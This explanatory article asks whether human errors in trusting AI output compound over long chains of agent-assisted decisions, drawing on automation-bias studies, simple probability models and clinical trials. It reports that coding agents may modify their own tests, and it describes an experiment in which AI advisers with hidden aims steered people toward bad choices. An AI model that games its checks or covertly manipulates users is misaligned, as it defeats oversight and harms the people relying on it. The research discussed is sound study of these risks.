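# Do human trust errors compound across long chains of AI-assisted decisions?

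## What is a trust error, and what would compounding mean?

A trust error is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or rejecting it when it is right. Researchers have studied this kind of error for decades, first with autopilots and industrial control systems, and mostly one decision at a time. Many AI systems now work through long series of steps, where each step uses the results of earlier ones and a person approves some of the steps. Whether trust errors get worse over such a series is a separate question from how often people make them. It is also hard to state clearly, because people use "compounding" for several different processes.

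Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to add a discount for returning customers. She gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with some autonomy. The agent reads the existing code and proposes a plan, which she approves. It writes the code, and she skims the changed lines and accepts them. It writes and runs tests, and when they all pass she tells it to carry on. It then writes a half-page summary of the work, and she approves the release. But the plan wrongly assumed that the shop's stored prices include sales tax. The code and the tests are both based on that assumption, so the tests pass, the summary correctly lists them as passing, and customers pay the wrong amount despite the developer's four approvals.

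A chain is a series of decisions like this, in which each step uses the accepted results of earlier steps. The developer is its overseer, the person who accepts, corrects or rejects the AI system's output. Her shortcuts are ordinary. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers often treated an agent's plan as a stand-in for what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries. Most of them worked at one large technology company and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Close reading would presumably be even harder on larger tasks.

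### Accepting and rejecting

A trust error is a mismatch between an output and the overseer's decision about it. There are four possible cases. The names in brackets come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | No error (correct adherence) | Trust error: under-trust (detrimental override) |
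| **Output is wrong** | Trust error: over-trust (detrimental adherence) | No error (corrective override) |

Other writers call these two errors over-reliance and under-reliance, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) do in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure them. We can also use the bottom row of the table to score a check. The check's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs it stops, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so the score also has to count the top row, where the outputs are correct.

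Accepting an output is only a rough sign of relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person may agree with an AI output because she had already reached the same view. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and abandons it for the AI's wrong one. This works well for a quiz or a diagnosis but poorly for the online shop, where the developer had no first answer because she never wrote her own version of the discount code. For chains of delegated work, whether the person accepts or rejects the output is the more usable measure.

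The two errors also have different consequences further down a chain. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisor and her peers, so at worst the chatbot has failed to help. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. This is a good reason to worry more about over-trust, but only when people have something sound to fall back on. A developer who rejects a correct plan usually asks the agent for another, which may be worse, so under-trust can also introduce errors into a chain.

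### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Strictly speaking, a trust error is an error of reliance. The distinction between trust and reliance comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation* (*Human Factors*), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it is influenced by workload, time pressure and self-confidence as well as trust. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because starting it takes too long. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may also have to rely on a system they trust little. A trust questionnaire therefore can't show whether someone accepts the right outputs. For that, a researcher needs to know which outputs were right and what the person did with each.

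Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds its capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Both matter for coding agents. If an agent is nearly always right about page layouts but often wrong about databases, an overseer who gives all its work the same moderate scrutiny will waste effort on the layouts and approve bad database changes, even if she judges its average reliability correctly. In practice, calibrated trust therefore means relying on the system according to how reliable it is on the case at hand, not just on average.

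One well-studied source of over-trust is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied it in aviation, described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software). In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two forms of the bias, errors of commission and errors of omission. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without verifying it, or even when other information contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it.

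Both forms can easily occur in software work. A developer commits an error of commission if she accepts an agent's recommendation to delete a function as unused while a list of the places that use it is open on her screen. If she overlooks a security hole because an automated scan raised no warning, that is an error of omission. The omission is harder to recognize as a decision because she relied on the absence of a warning without being asked to approve anything.

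Automation bias is a tendency that can lead to over-trust in a particular case, but some trust errors have other causes. For example, an overseer can read every line carefully and still miss a subtle bug. People can also be biased against automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as a case in which this opposite bias did harm.

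### Four processes that people call compounding

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh warn that an agent's small early failures "can quickly compound during execution". Similar warnings are common but rarely specify a mechanism. In banking, interest compounds because the bank adds it to the balance that earns the next interest. By that standard, trust errors would compound only if one error made another more likely or harder to notice. People use the word more loosely, for at least four processes.

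Accumulation is the simplest. A developer reviews small, unrelated changes for a year and misses one in twenty of the bad ones throughout. More bugs have got past her after a year than after a month, but only because she has reviewed more changes. Her earlier misses didn't cause later ones, so the errors haven't compounded the way interest does, though the total can become large over enough steps. The sign of pure accumulation is a miss rate that doesn't rise along the chain or depend on whether an earlier step went wrong.

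The online shop is an example of carry-over. The developer accepted a plan with a wrong assumption about tax, and the agent then wrote code based on it. The tests relied on the same assumption, so they hid a mistake they might otherwise have exposed. An accepted error can therefore make later outputs more likely to be wrong and make errors harder to detect.

A researcher in the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied described a case of the second kind. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves video data between the two without adjusting for the difference can shift every label by one frame. The program runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in a fly's walk.

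To detect carry-over, researchers need to compare two versions of the same chain, one with a wrong output accepted early on and one with a right output in its place. If later steps go wrong equally often in both, and checks catch errors equally well, there is no carry-over. Researchers can set up this comparison with a seeded error, a known mistake that they place in the work to measure whether a check catches it. They also have to decide whether to count wrong files or wrong judgements. If one bad assumption about tax spoils six files, that is six wrong files but only one wrong judgement. Counting files can therefore make one copied mistake look like several new ones.

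Declining scrutiny is a change in the overseer. She reads an agent's first ten requests of the morning closely but approves the sixtieth by reflex, so she misses an error she would have caught earlier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for overseers who stop paying close attention to what they approve. They suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate holds steady, and for overseers who disagree with the agent less often.

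Those signs are ambiguous, because an overseer who has learned the agent's habits might also review faster, and an improving agent would give her less to disagree with. Planted errors give clearer evidence. If she catches one early in a session and misses equally difficult ones late in it, with no other faults in the chain, her scrutiny has declined. The test has to compare early and late results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, links complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An overseer in those conditions may check poorly from her first approval, in which case her miss rate would be high but not rising.

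Checkers of the same work have shared misses when they overlook the same errors more often than they would if they judged independently. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gives two different agents the same prompt and feels more confident when their answers are similar. If both agents misread a software library in the same way, their agreement is very little evidence that the answers are right. To detect shared misses, researchers need each checker's verdict on the same set of wrong outputs, recorded before any checker sees the others' verdicts. They can then compare how often all the checkers miss an error with how often they would if their misses were independent, given each checker's miss rate.

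All four mechanisms can operate in one project. A faulty release might come from a tired reviewer, an inherited assumption, two reviewers who tend to miss the same errors, or bad luck over many steps. The final result won't show which of these happened, so evidence about mechanisms has to come from the individual steps.

Recovery works against all of these processes. It occurs when a later step exposes an earlier error and someone corrects it. Unlike an ordinary catch, it happens after the overseer has accepted the error. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents. One developer explained that an agent fills gaps in a plan by guessing, and that he can see the guesses only when he reviews the finished work. Recovery depends on whether a later step happens to be sensitive to the particular error. In the biology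 laboratory, the researcher plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. One line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. The same plot would not reveal labels that are one frame out.

Recovery also takes extra work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they have to review the code again each time an agent fixes something, since the agent may have changed other parts too. Each repair therefore adds steps to the chain, and people can miss errors at those steps too. To measure recovery, a study would follow errors after people accept them and record what share someone later corrects and how many steps that takes. A study that stops at approval leaves out recovery, so it may make chains look more fragile than they are.

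### Longer chains and scarcer attention

These distinctions have become more pressing as agents do more between human decisions. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers planned and supervised the work, and gave an agent only a few tasks at a time. Less than a year later, Park and colleagues had to add a stage called "Wait" to an older model of how people supervise machines. While waiting, some of the developers they studied planned work for another agent, and one said he might just watch YouTube. The same researchers also collected online discussions from the summer of 2026, in which a developer described agents that run "for days without interruption". Forum posts by keen users show what some people now do, but they are a poor guide to what is typical.

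The amount of code has grown too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one practitioner whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents, and another whose agents produced changes faster than people could review them. It also warns that agents may modify their own tests, which would weaken one of the checks developers rely on most. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, but 11 of the 21 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

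The effect of fewer check-ins on trust errors is unclear. They leave more room for carry-over, because an agent can build a lot on a bad assumption before anyone looks. But they might also reduce fatigue by sparing the overseer dozens of trivial approvals, unless she uses the time to supervise more agents. The question matters for regulation as well as for software teams. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems allow for human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*), and the value of that safeguard depends partly on how well people keep checking over a long run of decisions.

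AI safety researchers face the more general problem of how to check work that the checker could not have done. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people or weaker AI systems judge the work of stronger AI systems. For example, one system might criticize another's answer for a person to read, or two systems might argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Some proposals stack these checks, so that a person supervises a system that supervises a stronger one. Each verdict in the stack is an AI output that somebody has to accept or reject, so a trust error can occur at every level.

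## How fast can small misses add up over many steps?

A small chance of missing an error at each step can grow into a large chance of missing at least one over a whole chain, even if neither the agent nor the overseer gets worse along the way. Simple arithmetic shows how large that chance becomes and which changes in the agent or the overseer would matter most.

Suppose a coding agent does a job in 20 steps and an overseer checks each output before the next step starts. Call the agent's error rate e (the chance that any one output is wrong) and the overseer's catch rate d. An error slips through a step only if the agent makes one and the overseer misses it, so the chance of a slip at each step is

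r = e(1 − d).

If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and the overseer catches 80% of its errors, r is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. Each step is free of slips with probability 1 − r. If the steps don't affect one another, all n of them are free of slips with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one slip is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each step has an independent 1% chance of a slip, the probability of at least one slip in 20 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The expected number of slips is 20 × 1%, or 0.20. The probability is slightly lower because a few chains have more than one slip.

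With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, the chance of at least one slip passes one half at step 69 and reaches 63% after 100 steps. If the slip rate is r, the chance of an error-free chain falls to s after ln(s)/ln(1 − r) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an AI system completes. Halving the slip rate roughly doubles the length of chain that has an even chance of being error-free. Cutting the agent's error rate from 5% to 2.5% would halve the slip rate, and so would raising the overseer's catch rate from 80% to 90%.

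Engineers encountered the same arithmetic during the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed despite attempts to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser, a consultant to the developers, worked out that if a system needs every component to function, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. Lusser's law, as it is now known, assumes that components fail independently. An overseer's approvals may not be independent, because she can tire and one bad approval can lead to another. A developer may also find and fix an earlier mistake, whereas a part that fails in flight usually stays failed.

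### Fading attention and spreading errors

Suppose the overseer tires, and her catch rate falls evenly from 80% at the first step to 40% at the twentieth. The slip rate climbs from 1% to 3%, and the chance of at least one slip in the chain is about 33%, compared with 18% if her catch rate had stayed at 80%. Nearly two-thirds of the expected slips come in the second half of the chain.

An overseer who caught 60% of errors from start to finish would end up with almost exactly the same 33%. Nobody could tell from the total alone whether she had got worse or had never been very careful. The difference matters because a break might help a tired overseer but wouldn't do much for one who checks poorly from the start.

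If the catch rate stays at 80% but the first slip doubles the slip rate for the rest of the chain, perhaps because the agent is building on a wrong assumption, the expected number of slips rises only from 0.20 to about 0.22. The chance of at least one slip is still 18%, since the doubling starts only after a slip has happened. More than four-fifths of the chains never have a first slip. In the others, about ten steps remain on average, and doubling the rate from 1% to 2% over those steps raises the expected number of further slips from 0.1 to 0.2. Even if every further slip doubled the rate again, which is closer to how interest compounds, the expected total would still be about 0.22.

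If the first slip makes later ones ten times as likely, the expected number of slips rises to 0.36, and the chains that go wrong have about two slips each. But that is a drastic change, which would require the agent's error rate to rise from 5% to 50%, or to 20% while the catch rate fell to 50%. In longer chains, a smaller multiplier is enough to make a difference. Over 200 steps, doubling the slip rate after the first slip raises the expected number from 2.0 to 3.1, because most chains now have a first slip and it usually happens with many steps left.

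These figures count new misjudgements, not the files and tests that each one spoils.

### Errors that later steps expose

Carry-over makes an early slip worse, but later work can also bring it to light. Suppose each later step has a 10% chance, c, of exposing a standing error, which someone then fixes. The work is now always in one of two states, sound or faulty. At each step, sound work becomes faulty with probability r and faulty work becomes sound with probability c. If pₙ is the chance that the work is faulty after n steps, then

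pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 − c) + (1 − pₙ)r.

The first term is faulty work that stays faulty, and the second is sound work that goes wrong. For a chain that starts out sound, the solution is

pₙ = r/(r + c) × [1 − (1 − r − c)ⁿ].

With a slip rate (r) of 1% per step and a recovery rate (c) of 10%, the work has about an 8% chance of being wrong at step 20. The chance then levels off at r/(r + c), or about 9%, where errors are corrected as often as they are introduced, so another hundred steps would barely change it. Without recovery, it would keep climbing towards 100%.

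In the two-state model, fixing one standing error fixes them all. Tracking each error separately gives 8.4% at step 20 and a plateau of 9.5%, so this simplification makes little difference at these rates. It would matter more if slips were common.

A more serious problem is that some errors, like the fly labels that were one frame out, are much harder to expose than others. Suppose half of all errors have a 20% chance of being exposed at each later step, and the other half are never exposed. The average recovery rate for new errors is still 10%, but the plateau disappears because the hidden errors keep accumulating. The table gives the chance that the work contains an error under each assumption.

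| Assumption | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% slip rate, no recovery | 18% | 63% |
| Catch rate falls from 80% to 40% by step 20, then stays there | 33% | 94% |
| Slip rate doubles after the first slip | 18% (0.22 slips expected) | 63% (1.37 slips expected) |
| 10% recovery per step | 8% | 9% |
| 20% recovery for half of slips, none for the rest | 12% | 41% |
| Falling catch rate with 10% recovery | 18% | 23% |

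At 20 steps, the top and bottom rows both show an error in 18% of chains. A researcher who looked only at the finished work might conclude that the overseer's attention had held up, when recovery had made up for its decline.

Models of this type, called Markov chains, assume that what happens next depends only on the current state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method that fits larger Markov chains to step-by-step records of AI agents' runs and tests whether that assumption is reasonable. On controlled test data, the fitted models predicted success rates to within about five percentage points in runs not used for fitting. This is encouraging, but the method still needs testing on records of real software work.

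### The cost of rejecting good work

An overseer can also let fewer slips through by rejecting more outputs, so the calculation should include under-trust, meaning the correct outputs she rejects. About 19 of the 20 outputs in the example are correct. If she rejects 5% of correct outputs, she turns down about one per chain. At 30%, she turns down nearly six, or about eight counting the correct replacements she also rejects. At 15 minutes each, eight rejections take about two hours.

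Rejecting correct work can also let in errors. The formula for r takes for granted that a right output replaces every wrong one the overseer rejects. If the agent simply tries again, with the same 5% error rate, every new attempt is another chance for an error to get past her. Call the share of correct outputs she rejects f. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

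An overseer who catches 80% of errors and never rejects correct work has about a 19% chance of leaving at least one error over 20 steps. If she also rejects 30% of correct outputs, the chance rises to 26%, so indiscriminate suspicion makes the work less reliable as well as slower.

Usually, though, extra suspicion does catch some extra errors. If one overseer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, and a stricter one catches 90% and wrongly rejects 30%, the stricter overseer cuts the chance of a slip from 20% to 14% but spends about two more hours on each chain. That is more than 30 extra hours for each faulty chain avoided, which is probably worthwhile for a payment system but not for a prototype.

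She could save time by checking only the finished result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this arrangement, in which an AI system carries out a block of steps, a person checks the last output, and the system repeats the whole block if that output is wrong. They assume the steps fail independently, so a block of 20 steps that are each 95% accurate succeeds in only 36% of attempts and takes 2.8 attempts on average.

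They also assume that the final check works. If it catches only 80% of faulty results, about 26% of the results the overseer accepts will be faulty, compared with 19% if she checks every step equally well and rejects no correct work. That gap is small given that she now makes about two checks instead of twenty-one. But it stays that small only if she judges a finished program as well as she judges a single change, which seems doubtful when an early assumption affects both the code and its tests.

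### One fatal error or many harmless ones

The chance of at least one slip is often the wrong thing to measure, because it counts a misspelt comment the same as a wrong tax rule. Suppose one error in 20 is serious. If the overseer catches serious errors as often as the rest, the chance that at least one gets through a 20-step chain is about 1%. But serious errors may be harder to spot. If she catches 20% of them, the chance rises to nearly 4%, even though her overall catch rate could still be 80%.

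*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents an economic model of products that need many tasks done well, in which the size of a mistake matters. Kremer named it after the component whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker has a quality q, the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and the qualities multiply along the production process. Kremer notes that a quality of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time or one who always takes 5% off its value.

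Over 20 tasks, both workforces produce goods worth an average of 36% of their full value. In the first workforce, 36% of the goods are perfect and the rest are worthless, while in the second, every item is flawed and worth 36% of the maximum. The chance that an item has at least one flaw is 64% for the first and 100% for the second, so the workers who sometimes ruin everything look better by that measure. Average value doesn't distinguish the two workforces, and it is also the wrong measure for a space shuttle.

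The timing of a mistake also matters. In one version of Kremer's model, workers find defects between stages and stop working on spoiled goods. A late mistake then wastes more finished work, so the best workers go last. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself. This would suggest concentrating oversight near the end of a chain, but the reasoning depends on someone catching early mistakes before others build on them. At the online shop, the expensive mistake was in the plan, and nobody caught it before others built on it.

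Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* extends this kind of model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines haven't taken over. Overseers also have limited time, so a longer chain may lower their catch rate. If an overseer had to check 40 outputs in the time she used to spend on 20, and her catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, the chance that she misses at least one error would rise from 18% to 55%. If she had enough time to keep her catch rate at 80%, the chance would rise only to 33%.

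### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The agent's error rate, e, may also change during a task. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using data on agents that work without an overseer, so the evidence applies to e but not to the catch rate.

The data come from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares agents' success rates with how long the same tasks take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks on which the agent succeeds half the time. METR (2026) points out that this is not how long the agent can work on its own.

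Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work would have a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the same series formula as before, and the half-life in the 20-step example is 69 steps. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

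If an agent's failure rate is constant, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. Human success rates also fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, though Ord noted that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

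Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. Every AI model had a value below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at about 0.37. Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

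That may have been too hasty, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. If an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 2% chance of failing at each step of the others, its average failure rate starts at 1%. After 100 steps it has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the average rate among the remaining tasks is about 0.2%, even though the agent hasn't become more reliable on any of them. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

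Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves can't show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant, falls or rises during a task, since all three can produce the same curve if tasks differ in the right way. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a comparable two-hour task. If the rate falls as work goes on, success at the two-hour task should be more likely than two one-hour successes, because the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. If the rate rises, success at the two-hour task should be less likely.

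Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For all five leading models in METR's older data release, the results suggested a rising rate. This could be due to carry-over or to longer tasks being disproportionately difficult for AI systems. The result also depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that repeated runs don't share hidden causes of failure. In the newer release, the rising rate disappears when Zhao excludes tasks with estimated times and uses only those that METR timed people doing.

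Horizon estimates are least certain at high success rates, where overseers most need them. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the type of curve METR uses, and the data don't clearly favour either. Even the 50% figures depend on modelling choices. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Experiments that follow individual steps avoid some of these problems. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, mostly small or old ones, on artificial tasks of different lengths. A constant failure rate gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. So a constant-rate curve can fit the overall results well even when accuracy changes during a run. The drop is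 hard to interpret, because in tasks like these one early mistake can make later values wrong even if the model handles every later step correctly.

Sinha and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each step on whether it was right given the result before it. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This is direct evidence that errors carry over within an AI system, and it happened in larger models too. But versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models work out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. A coding agent often can't do that, because its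 next change has to build on the code it has already written.

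## How often do people accept a single wrong AI output?

The overseer in the 20-step example missed 20% of the agent's errors. That was a round number, and people in experiments usually do worse. In most trials they accept between a quarter and four-fifths of wrong outputs, though some experienced professionals accept far fewer. Much of the evidence comes from aviation and medicine, where researchers know the right answer and can compare people who saw wrong advice with people who didn't.

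### Students in a simulated cockpit

The classic experiment is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Skitka's report to NASA describes in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computerized aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

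Students without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41% (or 35%, based on another figure in the same report). Students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. In a second experiment with 144 students, the rates were 31% for missed events and 54% for wrong instructions followed.

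Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others, because the aid helped whenever it was right. They also underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have revealed that they relied on it too heavily.

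Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers on automation bias in 2012 and concluded that it "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields", as *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports. The same article describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants made decisions about teachers with the help of a numeric prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

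### Doctors and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarizes the best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

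Later trials used real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

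In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one of them. About half of the estimates were wrong.

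*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of them, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of those 140, and none of the errors were planted. The assistant also ran unseen during the other 120 consultations, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake without its help. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

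| Experiment | Advice that was wrong | Wrong decisions after wrong advice | Wrong decisions in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | 12 of 40 | 80% | 20% (right advice) |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | 12 of 40 | 55% | 18% (right advice) |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, junior residents | About half | 55% | 23% (right advice) |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, senior residents | About half | 11% | 9% (right advice) |
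| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 | 24% (across all six cases) | 10% (right advice) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 | 57% (same wrong diagnosis) | 40% (advice hidden) |

The 24% figure from Qazi and colleagues makes the doctors look more resistant to the errors than they were, because it includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those three, the 14-percentage-point gap between the groups would be about 29 points on the cases with flawed advice. Some doctors never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

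In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis 40% of the time, apparently because doctors and the AI found the same cases misleading, so automation bias can't explain all of the 57%. The difference of about 17 points is the right measure of how much harm the assistant's bad advice did, though it could be due to chance. For a chain, the 57% matters more, because a wrong diagnosis goes forward to the next step even if the doctor would have reached it alone. Doctors also included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (75% of consultations) than without it (62%).

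These trials used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Better models give wrong advice less often, but people won't necessarily be better at spotting it.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an adviser tries to steer people towards a bad choice, whereas the errors in the medical trials served no purpose. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in September 2026.

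The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each case had four possible answers, one of them clearly best. Participants rated the answers, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. The neutral adviser had instructions to help. The other two had a hidden scoring rule that gave them 100 points for steering the participant to a particular bad answer, 50 for any other bad answer and nothing for the best one. One of them also had a list of psychological tactics.

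With the hidden scoring rule, participants switched to a bad answer in about 60% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. These rates should be compared with those for the neutral adviser, because some participants switched to a bad answer with that one too, in 13% of emotional cases and either 28% or 36% of financial cases (the 2025 version gives both figures). The list of tactics made no reliable difference.

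In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called the adviser with only the scoring rule helpful, and 79% said the same of the one with tactics, though both advisers were working against them. Without being asked, 13% and 29% respectively mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports that a hidden aim moved preferences by as much as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 points for emotional problems. These were stated preferences about imaginary problems, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile, so the results may not apply to real purchases.

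In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants a simpler choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, while one that promoted the better fund increased them by more than 20. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had less influence than the chatbots. These results contrast with the experiments on civil servants, perhaps because a chatbot can present arguments, unlike a numeric prediction.

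### What moves the rate

Expertise usually helps, but the size of the benefit varies between trials. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans, and the AI marked a false aneurysm on half of them. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. In the mammography experiment, however, the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

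This difference may be partly because Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, whereas the residents in the breast-imaging trial saw wrong estimates about as often as right ones. Those wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the senior residents typically gave them the lowest possible confidence rating. Experience seems to protect people best when an error looks implausible to someone who knows the field. A coding agent's mistakes are often plausible, as the tax assumption at the online shop was.

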